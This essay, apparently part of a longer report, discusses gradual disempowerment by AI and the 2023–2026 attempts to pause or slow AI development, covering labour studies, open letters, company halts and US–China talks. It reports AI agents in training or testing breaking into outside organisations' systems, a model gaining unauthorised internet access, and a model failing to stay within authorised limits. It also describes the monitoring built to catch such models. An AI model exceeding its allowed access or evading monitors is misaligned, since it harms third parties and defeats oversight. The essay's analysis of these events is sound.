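Influence could shift a long way without anyone seizing it. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size. One requires human approval for important decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other does not and grows by 10%. After twenty years the first group is 2.7 times as large as it was, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to 28%. After fifty years its share is 9%, and its owners have much less influence than they started with, even though they are much richer.

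Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on. Ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to spread less, because those people did worse than their neighbours. If AI produces most news, entertainment and even companionship, a harmful idea could keep spreading as long as it held people's attention. One such idea might be that people should hand power to AI as quickly as possible.

The state also needs people, and a government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. The comparison is useful, but the paper is wrong to say that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say, which is closer to what Kulveit fears. Norway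 is an oil-rich democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil. Rulers also depend on soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd when automated forces would possibly obey.

Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Rich AI companies can pay to influence laws and the media, and voters who admire AI may not want to restrain it. The early stages may also look like success to many people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect their users, predicts that workers will compete with people working with AI before they compete with AI agents working alone.

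### Would people still own the machines?

The main economic objection is that people can lose their wages and still own the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. People with money would also still decide which films, news and companions to pay for. On this view, a few people would probably become extremely powerful, instead of everyone losing power. The notes include a guess that this outcome, or a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI that does what its makers intended.

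This would be little comfort to most people, since the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the country's shares. But the objection matters for policy, because if a few owners hold the power, a government can tax them or break up their companies, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for a general drift.

Supporters of Kulveit's argument reply that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people living on dividends have no other income. Ownership can also become a formality. British tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Opponents answer that Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, which makes the Crown's loss of power more like a sudden takeover than a gradual decline.

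The notes also argue that the few leaders who control the strongest AI, advised by truthful AI, would notice the danger and agree to stop it. That is possible, but leaders can understand a danger and still fail to agree on a plan, as American and Soviet leaders did over atomic bombs in 1946.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe the forces that speed up the decline but not those that would slow it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China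 controls its companies more tightly.

He is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is unrealistic, and Brown and Duguid made a similar complaint about Joy. But opposition can fail, as the machine-breakers' did. Screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed their scripts. A strike by workers whom AI can fully replace would put much less pressure on an employer.

### How much work AI has taken over

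AI companies' own research is the best place to look for the process Good described. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. An AI system can therefore take over a large share of research tasks without speeding research up much, perhaps because the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace.

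The results of an outside test were less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected the agents' results in both cases.

The clearest sign of lost jobs is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first study, a year earlier, found a relative decline of 13%. It compared workers within the same companies, so a bad year for one employer cannot easily explain the gap. But the 2026 paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and a gap between two groups does not measure total job losses, since employers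 may have hired other people instead.

Other studies have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay records and found almost no change in earnings or hours, but their data end in 2024 and are now old. More recently, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). In McKinsey's August survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

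AI use is spreading, though not explosively. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited Census Bureau figures showing that 22% of American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that rate, half of all firms would use it in just under five years. The survey question does not distinguish between firms that use AI to write a few emails and those that use it to run a department.

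This evidence does not support the idea that most people are already becoming redundant. It is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, because supporters of that theory would expect small effects at first, which makes it hard to test now. A long fall in workers' share of national income while output rises would support the theory.

### Nuclear and biological remedies

Szilard wanted to hide nuclear measurements from an enemy, but secrecy about AI would have to keep it from the companies that openly buy it to replace staff. If a few laboratories kept their best models to themselves, they would slow the replacement of workers elsewhere but gain an advantage. That could produce the concentration of power that Kulveit's critics consider more likely.

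Containment is also hard to apply to AI. Biologists kept altered bacteria inside the laboratory because nobody wanted them outside, whereas companies sell AI for people to use everywhere. An institution could still limit its dependence on AI. A hospital or tax office might keep enough trained staff to work without AI for a month, and practise doing so, which would preserve a realistic way to take back control.

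Inspectors can't look for missing material when a company automates its accounts, so they would need something else to measure. They could track the share of official decisions that a person can still reverse, or how long an agency could operate if its AI failed. Anthropic's figure for AI-led research is an early measure of this kind. But delegation to AI has no obvious danger point like the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that gradual loss of control has no single culprit or defining event. Much of the response would therefore have to come after AI is released, and would involve managing how society adopts it and making sure people can meet their needs.

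A ban on harmful use, like the one on biological weapons, depends on telling hostile purposes from peaceful ones. That distinction wouldn't protect workers from being replaced by AI, because automating a firm's accounts is plainly peaceful. A ban would instead have to list jobs that only people may do, which is practical for some public decisions. For example, in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Reserving ordinary office work for people would be far harder, because customers would pay more and foreign competitors could undercut the firms that complied.

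The taboo on using nuclear weapons is strong because their use is rare, visible and horrifying. Few people are horrified when someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter. People might object more strongly to giving AI public office, but even that taboo looks weak, since Albania's prime minister named an AI system as minister for public procurement in September 2025.

Deterrence needs an opponent to threaten. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed sabotaging a rival's bid for superintelligence, but no government would bomb a data centre for doing routine commercial work such as processing insurance claims. Ordinary people have long been able to deter those in power by going on strike or, as soldiers, refusing orders. That threat works only while somebody needs them, so replacing them with AI would weaken it.

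### An ordinary economic problem?

Many economists would expect ordinary policies to deal with lost jobs. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now, yet the rest found other work. David Ricardo's theory of trade gives a reason to expect the same with AI. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it is more productive to leave people the tasks where AI's advantage is smallest, as long as there are too few chips for AI to do everything. If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, people should also have time to adapt.

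Under Ricardo's theory, people would still have work, but it might not pay a living wage. If a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour and companies can keep adding machines, nobody will pay a person much more than a dollar an hour to do it. Governments would then have to make up the difference through taxes and benefits, or by giving citizens shares in AI companies. One proposal is to tax tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process.

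*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes rules for holding AI agents liable, treats most kinds of disempowerment as political problems, because people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. This is a good answer as long as votes still affect what governments do. Kulveit argues that votes may have less effect once governments no longer need their citizens' work or taxes.

The two sides therefore disagree about how long governments can wait. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most of the work until later, because people will have time to understand a slow problem and better AI to help solve it. The proposal for a token tax urges governments to pass one while they still have an incentive to, as they do today. In the United States, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government would notice a collapse in wages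 very quickly.

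## 2023–2026: attempts to pause or slow AI research

People who think governments are running out of time to deal with AI have mostly asked AI developers to slow down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Under the proposal, developers would halt for at least six months and use that time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. If the companies refused to pause, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

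No major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk's own new AI company released its first model in November 2023. In April of that year, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. For a while, OpenAI may therefore have been doing roughly what the letter asked without agreeing to it, but outsiders could not check.

In October 2025 the institute went further with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. Like the scientists who oppose mirror life, the signatories wanted to prevent something that did not yet exist. But a mirror cell would be unmistakable, while AI may approach superintelligence gradually, so developers could argue for years about whether they had reached the banned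 stage.

The next appeal came from AI companies' own employees and senior executives, who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports such preparation because companies that wait for an emergency may be unable to coordinate, or may have to use much worse methods. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A company can easily support that, since it does not have to slow down until somebody decides a slowdown is needed.

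Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same and that Musk had posted "Dario is right".

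### Refusals and a voluntary accord

Mark Zuckerberg was less persuaded. He pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse AI launch and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). His example shows that a company can hold back a product when it sees a problem, but it does not address Amodei's worry about companies that see a problem and carry on because their rivals will.

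President Trump refused to slow down, telling reporters after meeting Xi Jinping in September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the country was at least a year ahead of China. Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI), which contains the companies' voluntary promises to regulate themselves. None of the promises that the Associated Press reported requires a company to slow down. In November Trump still opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

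Some members of Congress disagree with him. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027.

### What the companies stopped

Several times in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into outside organisations' computers. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies then took some of the steps they had declined to take in 2023.

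On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It continued smaller training runs and moved safety research to new, more secure systems before other work.

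OpenAI also began to monitor its strongest models much more closely. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. The monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it covers. On a fixed supply of chips, that would reduce the monitored work by about 17%, or two months' worth a year. This ongoing loss of work could easily exceed the loss from the two-week pause.

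On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped all remaining training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences and then repaired the flaws they found. It said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which does not rule out every route.

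OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

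OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision stopped a product, so even someone who thinks controls should apply only at the point of use could support it.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests during the summer and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By then it had dropped an earlier promise, which had no time limit, to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

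Then on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused it, and that the company wanted better alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and better protection for its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees were moving to safety work. Smaller experiments continued, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), and Amodei promised a longer delay if he was not satisfied by January.

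### Speed limits in law

In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for rules that would bind everyone. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any it judged too dangerous. A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes his proposal for an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Amodei compared these limits on automated research to the control rods in a reactor.

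A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If each generation of models takes a year to produce the next, a 90-day wait makes the cycle a quarter longer. If it takes a month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. These figures are upper limits, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which regulators or companies could raise as safety methods improved. They did not say who would enforce it. They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently. Perplexity is also an odd measure of danger, because two models could predict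 text equally well while only one of them tried to escape a sandbox.

Critics suspect that AI companies want rules that would keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts it, because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument about AI is loud and public. Reed Albergotti of Semafor points out that a slower race would also help the labs' finances, since each new generation of models costs more to build. The companies' possible self-interest does not make the proposed rules bad, but it is a reason to look closely at which companies they would cover. Amodei left that for a regulator to decide.

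### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American rules would not bind Chinese developers. At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November the channel was still not working, and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

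Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement also doesn't limit what AI systems either country can train.

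Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The incident channel could still be useful without a treaty. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

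### Whether rivals make a halt impossible

OpenAI stopped much of its own AI research twice in 2026, which disproves the simplest form of the claim that AI research cannot be stopped. This does not show that a whole industry can stop, or that anyone can stop for long.

Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but it can gain by carrying on while the others slow down, and it falls behind if it stops alone. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may treat such an agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether it would be legal. A law that applied to every American developer would avoid the cartel problem.

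Trump's argument about China partly weakens his own case. If the United States is a year ahead, as he claimed, it can pause briefly without losing its lead. An 11-day halt would use up 3% of that lead, a six-week delay about 12%, and a six-month pause half, assuming that Chinese developers kept working at the same speed. They might slow somewhat, since they would have fewer new American models to learn from. A pause of several years would need Chinese agreement or a much larger lead than Trump claimed.

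### When a delay is worth its cost

The claim that stopping does more harm than good requires a comparison of two losses. A delay is worth it if

*Δp* × *L* > *B*,

where *Δp* is the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss the catastrophe would cause, and *B* is the benefit people forgo while they wait.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points.

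Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of extinction, and safety research halves that risk every five years. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 8.7%, and that 1.3-point gain easily justifies the delay. Each further year gains less. The fifth would gain 0.74 points, slightly less than the loss from waiting another year, so the best delay is about four years. But if safety research took fifteen years to halve the risk, even the first year would gain only 0.45 points, and no delay would be worth it. The best delay therefore depends on how much safer AI becomes during the wait as well as how dangerous it is now.

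More objected to Joy that a halt may backfire if only careful people observe it, and this can also change the answer. If this effect raised the risk by 0.6 points, the first year's net gain would fall to about 0.7 points, which is not enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom does a much more elaborate version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In response to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). If people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence could give them 1,400, building it raises their expected lifespan unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing them.

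That comparison is with never building superintelligence, so someone who accepts it can still want to wait ten years for better odds. Bostrom also models the timing, and under many of his assumptions the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause briefly near the end. He accepts that the best date could be much later if ordinary medicine could slow ageing, and he warns that badly designed pauses can do harm.

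Bostrom's result depends on considering only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all possible future lives, and counting them makes *L* larger and a long delay easier to justify. Bostrom explains in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned a separate analysis aimed at minimising the risk to humanity but set it aside. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the paper's accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and says he would rather not have his chance of reaching 65 depend on it.

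*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish decision-makers would accept more. Better safety methods may then only lead such people to go ahead sooner. If so, developers are the wrong people to decide when a pause should end.

### Stockpiled chips and missing models

A pause could make the next step more dangerous. If factories keep producing chips while nobody trains larger models, the first training run after the pause could be far larger than the last one before it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At the fourfold rate, the first run after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much compute, and developers would have skipped the intermediate models that might have revealed problems.

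This is a good argument against a long pause that ends all at once, but a weaker one against the six-month pause proposed in 2023, which would have allowed only a twofold jump. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger models. Regulators could also end a long pause in stages. If they doubled the permitted size every three months, developers would take a year to reach sixteen times the old limit and could study a new model at each stage.

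Safety researchers may need new models, because some faults appear only in capable systems. For example, researchers can't study how to stop a model from behaving differently in tests until a model can recognise a test. OpenAI and Amodei would both allow safety work during a slowdown, but the exemption is hard to define because training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Much safety work can also be done without new models, as METR and Redwood showed when they found weaknesses in systems OpenAI was already using.

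### Rules for products would have come too late

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against applying controls only to the use of AI. The agents attacked outside organisations while the companies were still training or testing them, so a rule limited to products would not have applied. OpenAI now says that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

People who oppose limits on research can reply that the remedy was better security, not less research. OpenAI's quick return to training partly supports this argument. But during the September pause, OpenAI evidently did not trust its defences enough to keep its strongest models running while it tested those defences. Rules that require laboratories to be secure may therefore also need to include a power to stop work when a laboratory turns out not to be.

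### Compared with the biologists' halts

The AI companies stopped for less time than the biologists did, and set their own conditions for starting again.

| Halt | Length | What stopped | Who decided | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–1975 | 7 months | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Scientists, at the request of Berg's committee | Containment rules agreed at Asilomar |
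| Bird flu, 2012–2013 | 1 year | Making H5N1 spread better among mammals | 39 researchers | National rules for the work |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | The company | Its own security and alignment checks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Remaining training, testing and tool use by its strongest models | The company | Repairs after its own agents attacked its defences |
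| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining of its next frontier model | The company | Its own standard for security and alignment |

OpenAI's September halt was broad for a company whose business depends on its models, since it covered nearly everything its strongest models did with tools. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic withdrew its existing products, so both could keep earning money. Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though the company also joined a major stock index and a broker recommended the shares that day.

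Berg's committee acted before anyone had demonstrated a danger, while OpenAI stopped only after its agents had harmed other people. Anthropic's November delay is closer to what the biologists did in this respect. But the biologists got laboratories around the world to stop the same experiments, while Anthropic's competitors did not have to wait.

The biologists also had to persuade more people before they resumed. They agreed on their rules in front of reporters, and the NIH could withdraw grants from laboratories that broke them. By contrast, OpenAI restarted training three weeks before it told the public. Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. These evaluators could at least examine the evidence before the next restart, but they would also need the authority to block the restart.
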